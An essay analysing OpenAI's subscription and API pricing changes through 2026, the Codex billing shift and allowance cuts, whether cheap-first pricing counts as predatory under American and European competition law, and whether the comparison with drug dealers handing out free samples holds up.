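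The comparison with a drug dealer implies that customers pay more and more for the same product. OpenAI now charges far less for the same level of capability, and more for stronger models. The lower prices don't help a programmer whose competitors all use the strongest model, but he is paying for an improvement as well as for his dependence. To support the comparison, a critic would need to show that OpenAI withdraws older models to push people towards expensive ones, or that the price of a new model has risen by more than its usefulness.

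### Tokens per task

A price per token can mislead in the same way as a price per sheet of paper, because what customers want is the finished letter. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, and OpenAI bills API customers for that reasoning as text the model has written. Suppose GPT-5.5 writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each of the light user's 500-token answers. His 300 questions a month now produce 750,000 tokens:

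$$0.3 \times \$5 + 0.75 \times \$30 = \$24$$

This is more than he would have paid for GPT-4, even though GPT-5.5 costs half as much per token written and a sixth as much per token sent. The 2,000 figure is invented, and a customer can usually reduce the amount of reasoning, but the example shows why the table of list prices understates what a demanding user pays.

A supplier can also raise the number of tokens by cutting text into smaller pieces, without changing the model's behaviour. Willison worked out that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was about 1.4 times as expensive as Opus 4.6 once he allowed for its new way of dividing text.

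OpenAI's most recent models went in the opposite direction. micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026) analyses a system in which two models attempt the same real task and developers compare the results. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned about as much as their opponents. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November, reasoned so much less that they stood out. micjm believes OpenAI tuned them to save money, and reports that many users disliked them.

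For someone who pays per token, using fewer tokens per task is a price cut if the work is just as good. If the model now stops thinking too early and he has to ask twice, he may have saved nothing. That would be the decline in quality that Farrell and Klemperer warn about. These tests come from one blogger and one system, so they are a reason to check GPT-6.2's quality but don't prove that it fell.

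### The Codex billing change

In April 2026, OpenAI began measuring Codex usage in tokens instead of messages. Willison quotes the notice on OpenAI's price list. The change applied from 2 April to Plus, Pro, Business and new Enterprise plans, and from 23 April to existing Enterprise customers, including schools, hospitals and governments.

Suppose two programmers each send Codex a hundred messages. One asks for small corrections that take 50,000 tokens each, and the other asks it to reorganise whole programs, which takes 500,000 tokens each time. They send the same number of messages, but the second uses ten times as many tokens. The change to counting tokens therefore helped people with small requests and hurt people who gave Codex long jobs, which agents had recently become good at.

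Individual subscribers still paid a flat fee, so the change affected only how quickly they used up their allowance. It affected enterprise customers more. OpenAI states Codex prices in credits, and as far as Willison could tell, the credits match each model's API price exactly. He had assumed that companies got discounts like his, but found that they were paying the full list price. A company would have owed $980 for his month of Codex use, almost ten times the $100 he paid.

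OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and this new best model cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4. A large customer could start being billed by usage that same day, though it could keep using GPT-5.4.

This is the part of OpenAI's price record that best supports the critics. Businesses got used to programming agents under generous terms, then OpenAI withdrew those terms, and the effective price for heavy business users rose sharply. Willison thinks OpenAI and Anthropic had discovered that companies value these agents enough to pay properly for them, and that contracts of a year or so would hold customers to the new rates. He says this with some admiration, since the best pricing advice he ever got was that a customer should wince and then say yes, but a critic can describe the same events as a trap.

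After raising prices, OpenAI was considering cuts by June to win customers from Anthropic, but a lower price per token would not bring back a flat fee.

### The $200 plan in autumn 2026

OpenAI was unusually generous to individual subscribers over the summer. When it released GPT-5.6 in July, it lifted the limit on how much of their weekly allowance they could use in any five hours. It also kept refilling allowances early. The website Codex Resets had recorded 35 of these refills by mid-July, an average of one every nine days. OpenAI gave some to celebrate reaching seven, eight and nine million users of Codex and Work, a mode in which ChatGPT carries out long tasks by itself.

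Those 35 refills came over about 43 weeks. Someone who had always just used up his allowance when a refill arrived would have received at most 78 weekly allowances instead of 43, which is 81% more for the same fee. These free refills aren't on any price list, and when they become rarer, a heavy user's effective price rises without any announcement.

OpenAI began tightening its usage limits on 25 August, when it brought back the five-hour limit for Plus. *Bad news* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who runs ChatGPT and Codex at OpenAI, said this would help the company manage its computers while keeping the weekly allowance generous. He added that casual users often used up a week's allowance by accident and were confused. The five-hour limit restricts people who want to do a week's work in one day, but unlike a smaller weekly allowance, it takes nothing away from those who spread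 their work over the week.

After GPT-6 Astra arrived, OpenAI stopped selling the $200 plan to new customers on 10 September, citing unprecedented demand, but kept selling the $100 plan. Keverenge (2026) reported in *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* that sign-ups would reopen on 30 September at the same fee, but with about half the previous allowance, measured at API prices.

OpenAI announced at its developer conference on 29 September that the included use of Work and Codex would halve for existing subscribers too, from 30 October (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*). It launched the $500 plan the same day and promised not to bring the five-hour limit back to the $200 plan.

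What halving an allowance does to the effective price depends on how much of it a person uses. As an illustration, assume that the old allowance was still worth the $14,000 a month that SemiAnalysis measured in June:

| Use wanted per month, at API prices | Paid per $100 of use, before | Paid per $100 of use, after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $490 | $40.82 | $40.82 | none |
| $7,000 | $2.86 | $2.86 | none |
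| $10,500 | $1.90 | $2.86 | 50% |
| $14,000 | $1.43 | $2.86 | 100% |

Nobody who used less than half of the allowance would have lost anything, including the programmer from the earlier example (first row). The heaviest users would have paid twice as much for each unit of work, which would still have been a bargain. At the 75% API margin that SemiAnalysis assumed, OpenAI would still have lost about $1,550 a month on each of them, down from $3,300. The cut would have reduced the subsidy but not recovered any of the money already spent on these customers.

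The halving would also have removed the advantage of buying the larger plan if the $100 plan's allowance had stayed the same. In June the $200 plan included four times as much use as the $100 plan. After the halving, it would have included twice as much for twice the price.

OpenAI argued that subscribers would hardly notice, because its models had become cheaper to use. The argument holds for anyone who could switch to a model at half the price per token, because half the dollars would buy the same number of tokens. But it fails for a subscriber who had signed up to use Astra, because $14,000 would buy 424 of the $33 requests that Next described and $7,000 would buy only 212.

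Many subscribers didn't accept the argument. On 29 October, the day before the cut was due, Sottiaux announced that OpenAI was "doubling all usage limits" on the three Pro plans and on Business Premium. *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) quotes the whole post, in which he also says that use of Work and Codex on Pro 200 "will stay the same". Both statements can be true if OpenAI doubled the new, halved allowance. Existing $200 subscribers would then keep their original allowance, while those who had joined in October would get double what they had bought. Subscribers at $100 and $500 gained the most, because OpenAI hadn't planned to cut their allowances.

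The largest allowance cut OpenAI announced in 2026 never applied to people who already had the plan, and it applied to new customers for about a month. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of any of these allowances, so subscribers can't verify the doubling without measuring it themselves.

### The billing error and the shared allowance

Less than a month later, heavy subscribers found their allowances running out sooner again. On 25 November, OpenAI sent them a four-sentence email, reproduced in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* (Gupta, 2026). OpenAI said that some requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had used less of the allowance than it intended since the models launched eight days earlier. It said it had now fixed the mistake and wasn't changing the subscription fee.

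The email gave no figures, but Sottiaux did. Compared with the week before, people would reach their limits 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on Sol, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Admits GPT-6.2 Billing Error*. If an allowance drains 1.4 times as fast, it pays for 1/1.4 of the work:

$$\frac{1}{1.4} = 71\%, \qquad \frac{1}{1.25} = 80\%$$

Subscribers who used up their allowance on Astra therefore got 29% less work done for the same fee, so each piece of work cost them 40% more. On Sol, they got 20% less done, so each piece cost 25% more.

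These numbers start from a week when OpenAI undercounted use. 凤凰网's *OpenAI承认GPT-6.2计费出错* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the allowance still lasted longer with the new models than with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI didn't charge anyone for the undercounted use, and it gave every subscriber from Go upwards one free refill to use when they liked. Eight days would have been a very short time for the company to get people used to a low price before raising it. But the episode shows how little subscribers can check, because nobody outside OpenAI could have told whether the discount was a mistake or the correction was a price rise.

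Merging Chat, the ordinary conversation mode, with Work had a longer-lasting effect. Until then, Work and Codex had shared one allowance and Chat had its own, so a subscriber who had used up Codex for the week could still discuss the same problem with one of ChatGPT's reasoning models. From December, all three draw on a single allowance on the Plus, Pro and Business plans, counted in tokens rather than messages, according to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*. Conversations with Instant, the quick model for everyday questions, don't count towards it. OpenAI's notice dates the change to December, though a Chinese report had given 31 October.

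Whether this is a price rise depends on the size of the shared allowance. Keverenge (2026) noted in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that OpenAI hasn't disclosed that size. If the shared allowance were as large as the two old ones together, nobody would lose. A person who used all of both could carry on as before, and someone who only wrote code could now also use the allowance he used to leave idle in Chat.

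However, an OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that a small number of heavy users might run out earlier, although most subscribers wouldn't reach their limits more often, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI合并ChatGPT聊天与工作模式 两者共享使用额度* (2026). That can only happen if the shared allowance is smaller than the sum of the old ones, or if long conversations use up more of the allowance now that OpenAI counts tokens instead of messages. The effective price has gone up for these users, but only OpenAI knows by how much.

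Subscribers had been complaining since OpenAI emailed them about the merger in early November, and one of them supplied the headline for TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*. On 1 December, TechRadar's *'I'm already down 25% in seven minutes!'* quoted a Plus subscriber on Reddit whose five-hour allowance would have lasted 28 minutes at that rate. A single post can't show what is typical, and this person may have given a large model a large job. But Plus subscribers have reason to feel worse treated than Pro subscribers, since they got the five-hour limit back in August and weren't included in October's doubling.

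### Was OpenAI short of computers?

A shortage of computing capacity would explain much of this even if OpenAI had no plan to exploit dependent customers. Albergotti reads September's new plans as a sign of such a shortage, and Altman told investors in March that prices would rise if OpenAI had too few computers.

The pause in sign-ups is the best evidence for a shortage. A company that thought its subscribers couldn't easily leave would want as many as possible, but for almost three weeks OpenAI turned away people offering $200 a month. It may have been glad to lose some of them, since expensive plans attract the heaviest users. But it could have signed them up with a lower allowance, as it did when it reopened the plan.

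OpenAI's explanations aren't consistent. In August, Sottiaux said that the company had to manage its computers. A month later, OpenAI attributed the smaller allowance on the $200 plan to "our increasingly efficient models", but greater efficiency would be a reason to keep the allowance the same and enjoy lower costs. The October reversal is also hard to explain by a shortage, since a company that has run out of computers can't usually double what it offers overnight.

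Two explanations could reconcile them. OpenAI may have gained capacity in October, from new data centres or more efficient models. Or the doubling may have required little extra computing, because most subscribers never came near the old limit. In that case, the planned cut wouldn't have saved much computing either, except on the few people who used up their plans, and OpenAI's motive was probably to lose less money on them.

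A company short of computers and a company seeking better margins will make many of the same decisions, because sellers normally ration scarce goods by charging more. But limits caused by a shortage should loosen when new computers arrive, while a company profiting from its users' dependence has no reason to loosen them. OpenAI's limits loosened in July, tightened in August and September, loosened in October and tightened for some users in December. This looks more like a company struggling to match supply with demand than one steadily raising the price.

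OpenAI's treatment of new and existing customers in September also fits the drug comparison badly. A dealer offers new customers a bargain, then charges them more once they are regulars. OpenAI gave new customers the smaller allowance first, let existing customers keep the old one for another month, and dropped the cut when they complained.

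## Is cheap-first pricing wrong, and is the drug-dealer comparison fair?

OpenAI's price changes in the autumn of 2026 look improvised, but that doesn't rule out a plan. To show that OpenAI wronged its users, and not just that some now pay more, critics need evidence of what it intended. The best they have is documents from 2024 in which OpenAI told potential investors that it would more than double the price of Plus. It hasn't done so, and the documents don't show that it was counting on users' dependence.

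### How OpenAI chose $20 and $200

By its own account, OpenAI set its first price in a hurry. *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Altman recalled launching ChatGPT without a business model. He said that at a meeting that December, he offered to consider any idea for paying for it because "we can't go on". He remembered testing prices of $20 and $42. People were happy with $20 but thought $42 was a little too much.

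In an interview that Willison excerpts, Turley said that during the same weeks he had a "kind of panic attack" over how urgently OpenAI needed subscriptions, and posted a Google Form on Discord with the four questions "you're supposed to ask" about a price. He probably meant a standard survey that asks at what price a product would seem suspiciously cheap, a bargain, expensive, or too expensive to consider. Those questions measure what people would pay now, not after a year of relying on the product. Turley has since wondered whether he set the price too low, because so many other companies copied it.

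The $200 plan is slightly better evidence against the idea that OpenAI used low prices as bait, because Altman expected the plan to make a profit and called the loss "insane". A company that sells at a loss to draw customers in would normally expect the loss.

### The plan to charge $44

Willison also quotes a New York Times article by Mike Isaac and Erin Griffith about OpenAI's finances in 2024, when roughly 10 million people paid for ChatGPT. The company expected to raise the $20 fee by $2 before the end of that year and then "aggressively raise it to $44 over the next five years". The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to double ChatGPT's price in five years* adds that the figures came from documents OpenAI had prepared for potential investors.

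So OpenAI has at least once planned the price rise that critics predict, and it told investors but not subscribers. The planned price was slightly higher than the $42 that people balked at in 2022.

But a company can plan such a rise without believing that its customers are hooked. Suppose that a Plus subscriber costs $7 a month to serve, roughly what OpenAI's 2025 margins imply. OpenAI earns $13 from him at $20 and would earn $37 at $44. It would make more money at the higher price as long as it kept this share of its subscribers:

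$$\frac{20-7}{44-7} = 35\%$$

Almost two-thirds of subscribers could cancel and OpenAI would still break even on the price increase. It may also have expected ChatGPT to improve enough to make $44 a fair price. People raising money also like to show investors growth.

OpenAI never added the $2. If it had raised the fee steadily towards $44, Plus would have cost about $31 by December 2026. According to *OpenAI Projects ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions To Drop By 80%* (2026), a post on Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, that quotes The Information, OpenAI instead forecast early in 2026 that Plus would shrink from 44 million subscribers to 9 million during the year, while Go would grow from 3 million to 112 million. Since Go costs between $5 and $8 a month, depending on the country, the average fee across the two plans would fall from about $19 to between $6 and $9.

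OpenAI expects to lose four-fifths of its Plus subscribers within a year, so it isn't relying on them to accept a doubled fee. This holds even though, as a critic could point out, Go gets more people used to paying and OpenAI still has until 2029 to reach $44.

Most of what OpenAI did has other explanations. Heavier use than expected explains the loss on the $200 plan, a shortage of computers could explain the pause in sign-ups, and competition probably explains why the $2 increase never came. None of these explains the $44 forecast, which could reflect confidence in the product or confidence that users would be stuck. An internal estimate of how much more people will pay after six months of use, or a list of the users least able to cancel, would help show which. The passages that Willison and The Decoder reproduce are about prices, users and revenue.

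### The American test for predatory pricing

Competition law calls cheap-first pricing predatory when a company sells below cost to drive out or discipline rivals, then charges more once they no longer compete. The American test for predatory pricing comes from the Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), a case about cigarettes.

Liggett, a struggling tobacco company, began selling unbranded cigarettes in 1980 at about 30% below the usual list price. Brown & Williamson, which was losing customers to them, brought out its own version and gave wholesalers larger rebates. Liggett sued, arguing that Brown & Williamson was selling at a loss to force Liggett to raise its prices. A jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and the Supreme Court agreed with him.

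The Court required proof that the price was below an appropriate measure of the seller's costs and that the seller had a reasonable prospect of recovering its losses through higher prices later. Under the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies, the plaintiff must meet a stricter version of the second requirement by showing a "dangerous probability" of recovery. The Court accepted that a jury could find that Brown & Williamson had sold below cost for 18 months and had meant to harm competition. Liggett still lost because Brown & Williamson had little chance of recovering its losses. The Court reasoned that if a seller never recovers its losses, its customers have simply paid lower prices.

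Recovering losses is especially hard for a company that has to share the later profits with competitors. Brown & Williamson had 11 to 12% of the market, so the whole industry would have had to earn about $9 in extra profit for the company to recover each $1 it lost. In general, if a seller's market share is *s*, the industry has to earn 1/*s* dollars in extra profit for the seller to recover $1. If OpenAI's share were 40%, a hypothetical figure, the industry would have to earn $2.50.

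The sums alone wouldn't defeat a case against OpenAI. Take the roughly $4 billion that it spent on serving free users in 2025 and suppose that it waits five years to recover the money, at 10% interest. It would need $6.4 billion:

$$\$4\text{ billion} \times 1.1^5 = \$6.4\text{ billion}$$

Spread over 100 million paying users, that is about $5.40 a month for a year. But OpenAI would have to charge this on top of the competitive price, and customers would have to keep paying it. OpenAI spent the summer of 2026 cutting prices because it feared losing business to Anthropic and the Chinese companies, so it was poorly placed to charge more.

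Proving that OpenAI sold below cost would also be difficult. The Court left open which measure of cost to use, but Liggett and Brown & Williamson agreed on average variable cost, which counts only the costs that rise and fall with output. That includes most of the cost of inference but not the cost of training. OpenAI's paying customers as a group probably pay enough to cover their own inference, so a plaintiff would have a stronger case against the free version. OpenAI could reply that the free and paid versions are one product whose revenue roughly covers its costs.

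The Court added that a judge can dismiss a case early if new competitors can easily enter the market, or if the seller lacks the spare capacity to take over its rivals' customers and can't get it quickly. OpenAI turned away its own customers when it stopped selling its $200 plan for almost three weeks in September 2026, which suggests it lacked the capacity to take over Anthropic's.

### The European test

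European law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Its test for predatory pricing comes from a 1991 judgment against the chemical company AKZO (published by the legal database BAILII). ECS, a smaller company, sold bleaching agents and other additives to flour mills, then began selling one of them to plastics makers, who were AKZO's customers. AKZO threatened to undercut ECS in flour additives, at a loss if necessary, unless ECS left the plastics market. An AKZO manager wrote a detailed plan for the price cuts, with figures.

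The court treated a dominant company's price below average variable cost as abusive, because the company loses money on every sale and can only be hoping to eliminate competitors. It treated a price above average variable cost but below average total cost as abusive only if the price was part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. In 1981 one of AKZO's additives had variable costs of £298 a tonne and total costs of £558, and AKZO offered it to a group of mills for about £518. That price was between the two, so the written plan was important evidence.

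ChatGPT as a whole was probably in the upper band in 2025. Its revenue roughly covered the cost of serving all its users but fell far short of total costs once research was included. A European case would therefore need evidence that OpenAI meant to eliminate a competitor, which a forecast of a $44 subscription does not provide. The free version alone is in the lower band, but the court's reasoning doesn't fit it well, because OpenAI has reasons to give ChatGPT away other than eliminating competitors, such as selling advertisements and finding future subscribers.

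Much would also depend on whether a court treated the computers as a fixed or a variable cost. AKZO argued successfully that its labour was a fixed cost, because its wage bill didn't vary with its output. OpenAI could argue the same about computers it rents under long contracts and pays for whether or not anyone uses them. That would lower its variable cost and make its prices look less predatory. But its inference costs quadrupled in 2025 as use grew, which suggests that they are variable.

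European regulators can prove predatory pricing without showing that the company could recover its losses. The Court of Justice settled this in 2009 in a case about Wanadoo, a French internet provider, according to CMS's *ECJ clarifies test for predatory pricing*. The European Commission had fined Wanadoo €10.35 million for the prices it charged for internet access from March 2001 to October 2002. The Commission found that these prices were part of a plan to pre-empt the high-speed internet market at a key phase in its development (Gibson Dunn, 2007). Wanadoo unsuccessfully argued that it had a right to match its competitors' prices.

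The Wanadoo case is probably the closest precedent for a case against OpenAI. Wanadoo was also selling a new technology below full cost while people were choosing a supplier, and it wrote in an internal note that profits would come only later. But it also wrote in that note that it aimed for a dominant market share, which is more damaging than anything reported from OpenAI's forecast.

The European test applies only to a company that is already dominant. AKZO had about 50% of its market. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026) explains that, under guidelines the Commission adopted in September 2026, dominance is generally unlikely below a 40% market share, though not impossible. Whether OpenAI passes 40% depends on how the market is defined. OpenAI earned roughly 37% of its combined revenue with Anthropic in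 the third quarter of 2026, and including Google would lower that share. In a market for consumer chatbots alone, OpenAI's share would be much higher.

The Commission considered making such cases easier to prove. Its 2024 draft guidelines would have let it presume that predatory pricing shuts out competitors unless the company proved otherwise. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) reports that the final text moved away from that approach after heavy criticism.

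Neither test depends on whether customers are addicted. A company could addict its users and raise the price tenfold without breaking these rules, provided it hadn't sold below cost to weaken a rival. The European rule closest to the critics' complaint is in another part of Article 102, the treaty provision on dominant companies, and forbids those companies to impose unfair prices. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) cover only conduct that excludes competitors. A customer relying on the unfair-pricing rule would have to show that OpenAI is dominant and charges far too much, and it is hard to argue that a $20 fee unchanged since 2023 is far too high.

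### Two lawsuits from 2025

At least two American antitrust suits have involved ChatGPT, but neither accuses OpenAI of charging too little. In August 2025 Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over ChatGPT's exclusive inclusion in Apple's software. JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* reports their allegation that OpenAI has 80% of the market for generative AI chatbots. xAI sells a competing chatbot and had a strong incentive to define the market narrowly, but a court that accepted the figure would probably find OpenAI dominant.

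The second suit, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation*, is a class action from October 2025 that alleges nearly the opposite of predatory pricing. The plaintiffs claim that Microsoft used an exclusive agreement to limit OpenAI's supply of computing power, which restricted what ChatGPT could offer and limited how far its price could fall, according to Briefly's *Microsoft accused of trying to manipulate AI pricing via its OpenAI investment*. Microsoft replied that the partnership promotes competition. If the plaintiffs are right, ChatGPT's customers have been paying too much all along, even at the low early prices.

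### What would make it wrong

Cheap-first pricing can be legal and still be morally shabby. Someone might object that the seller exploits a weakness he created, hides the later price, or leaves the buyer worse off than if the buyer had never started. Familiar free or cheap offers help show how much each objection matters.

| Offer | Does it create a need? | Does the buyer know the later price? | Can the buyer go back? |
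|---|---|---|---|
| Free newspaper trial | No | Yes, normally | Yes, by cancelling |
| Early Uber fares | Slightly, if she sells her car | No | Usually |
| Free infant formula | Yes, because a mother who stops breastfeeding can lose her milk | Yes, from the shop shelf | Often not |
| Free cigarettes | Yes | Yes, from the packet | With great difficulty |

Free cigarettes and formula are worse than the other two offers in the table because the sample itself damages the buyer's ability to do without the product. Under the World Health Organization's 1981 code on breast-milk substitutes, manufacturers should not give samples to mothers, and the United States banned free cigarette samples in 2010. Hiding the later price can also make an offer worse, but it doesn't explain why free cigarettes are the worst of all, since smokers know exactly what the next packet will cost. Uber's early passengers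 had no idea what they would be paying five years later, and few people think Uber seriously wronged them.

For most people, the free version of ChatGPT is closer to the newspaper trial. They can stop using it and be about where they were before. The exception is a student who has ChatGPT write his essays and never learns to write them himself. He is more like the mother with the formula, because the free product replaced an ability he should have been developing. There is some evidence that students who use AI understand less of what they get right.

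But the student would be just as badly off if ChatGPT stayed free forever, or if he had used Gemini instead. His complaint is about what the product does to his education. A higher price later would add only a little to the harm.

### When a higher price harms the buyer

Take the earlier example of a programmer who used to finish 10 tasks a week, now finishes 25 with an AI agent, and would manage only 8 without it. Suppose each task is worth $100 to him. Losing the agent would cost him $1,700 a week, so he would pay up to that much to keep it. Compared with his old self, though, the agent gives him only $1,500 a week. If *v* is what the product adds, *l* the value of the skill he has lost, and *p* the price, then he keeps paying but is worse off than if he had never started when

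$$v < p < v + l$$

Here the harmful range is $1,500 to $1,700 a week. OpenAI's most expensive plan for individuals costs $500 a month. The range widens as a person loses more skill, and it starts at a much lower price for someone who gains little from the product. A user who gains $10 a month and has lost an ability worth $30 a month would be worse off paying $20, but might pay it anyway.

Some people would say that a buyer can be exploited without being harmed. If a mechanic charges a stranded driver $500 for a tow that costs $100 to provide, the driver may be glad to get the tow and still have a grievance. By this standard, OpenAI would wrong a dependent customer whenever it used that dependence to charge more than a competitive price. This is the more plausible version of the complaint, and it depends on whether OpenAI's customers can go elsewhere. As long as Anthropic and Google offer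 something similar, OpenAI can't charge its customers much more than a competitive price.

In Farrell and Klemperer's model, the customer who pays too much later got an equal discount at the start, so he has lost nothing overall. In real life, the people who get the discount may not be the ones who later pay too much. Someone who used ChatGPT heavily in 2023 and then quit benefited from the early discount, while a person who first subscribes to Plus in 2029 may pay the higher price without ever having received it.

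OpenAI looks worst on candour. It gave investors a five-year price forecast while subscribers saw only the current fee, and it still doesn't publish the size of its allowances. In its defence, hardly any company tells customers what it hopes to charge in five years, and a monthly subscriber can cancel when the fee goes up. Free users, however, were later shown advertisements they hadn't been told to expect. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* reports OpenAI's assurances that it would label the advertisements, keep them away from sensitive subjects such as mental health, and not let advertisers see users' data. The Center is sceptical, given how other technology companies have behaved. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for two years may reasonably mind the advertising more than paying another $2 a month.

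### What drug dealers do

The comparison in the Futurism headline, which Tangermann calls insightful, assumes that drug dealers give free samples to beginners, but they mostly don't. For *There's No Such Thing as a Free Lunch*, Coomber (2003) interviewed 21 jailed dealers and 60 opiate users in Britain. The dealers gave free drugs mainly to people they already knew and trusted, to keep good customers rather than to recruit people who weren't addicted. They didn't use credit to trap anyone either. Raves were a partial exception, since dealers there sometimes made offers to strangers.

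The story that drug dealers give out free samples is about a century old. Ladegaard (2018), in *Instantly Hooked*, finds it in the New York Times in 1924 and in modern police warnings about ecstasy pills disguised as Halloween sweets. He argues that the method would be bad business because addiction takes time to develop, even with heroin, and a dealer who may soon be arrested can't count on profiting from it.

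Ladegaard wanted to know whether dealers behave differently online, where they can sell anonymously to strangers, so he collected ten months of data from Agora, a hidden website where 2,116 sellers made about 460,000 sales. Sellers commonly offered samples of every major type of drug, often for a few dollars or less, though samples made up less than 2% of sales. They were mostly a way for new sellers to earn a reputation. The typical nearly free sample came 34 days into a seller's time on the site, compared with 119 days for an ordinary sale, and sellers preferred to give samples to experienced customers who would write a review. Some refused to deal with "junkies" who were only after free drugs.

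However, he also found that sellers who distributed 10% more cheap samples of opioid painkillers sold about 2.6% more of those painkillers. He found a similar link for other prescription drugs, but none for cocaine and other stimulants, or for opioids as a whole. He suspects that a sample reassures buyers that the pills came from a real pharmaceutical factory. Because the buyers were anonymous, he couldn't tell whether any of them had become addicted through a sample.

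Evidence on crack pricing also counts against the headline's comparison. In *An Economic Analysis of a Drug-Selling Gang's Finances* (2000), the economist Steven Levitt and the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh studied a crack-selling gang's account books and found that the gang cut its prices during wars with rival gangs, sometimes to below cost. These cuts resemble OpenAI's price war with Anthropic more than they resemble a free trial.

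So the Reddit user was comparing OpenAI with a kind of dealer who hardly exists. That doesn't clear OpenAI, because the reasons the method fails for dealers don't apply to it. OpenAI can operate openly for years, has investors to cover the early losses, and can give its product to hundreds of millions of strangers. Tobacco companies had the same advantages, and they did hand out free cigarettes. They would have made a better comparison, except that nicotine is strongly addictive and the evidence doesn't suggest that ChatGPT is for ordinary users.

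The comparison is accurate about the free product, the written plan for a much higher price, and the minority of users who would find it painful or expensive to stop. The claim that OpenAI lures in beginners and then charges them more fits its record poorly, since its free users still pay nothing. The free refills OpenAI gave Codex subscribers in 2026 more closely resemble the practice of the real dealers Coomber described, who gave extras to customers they wanted to keep.
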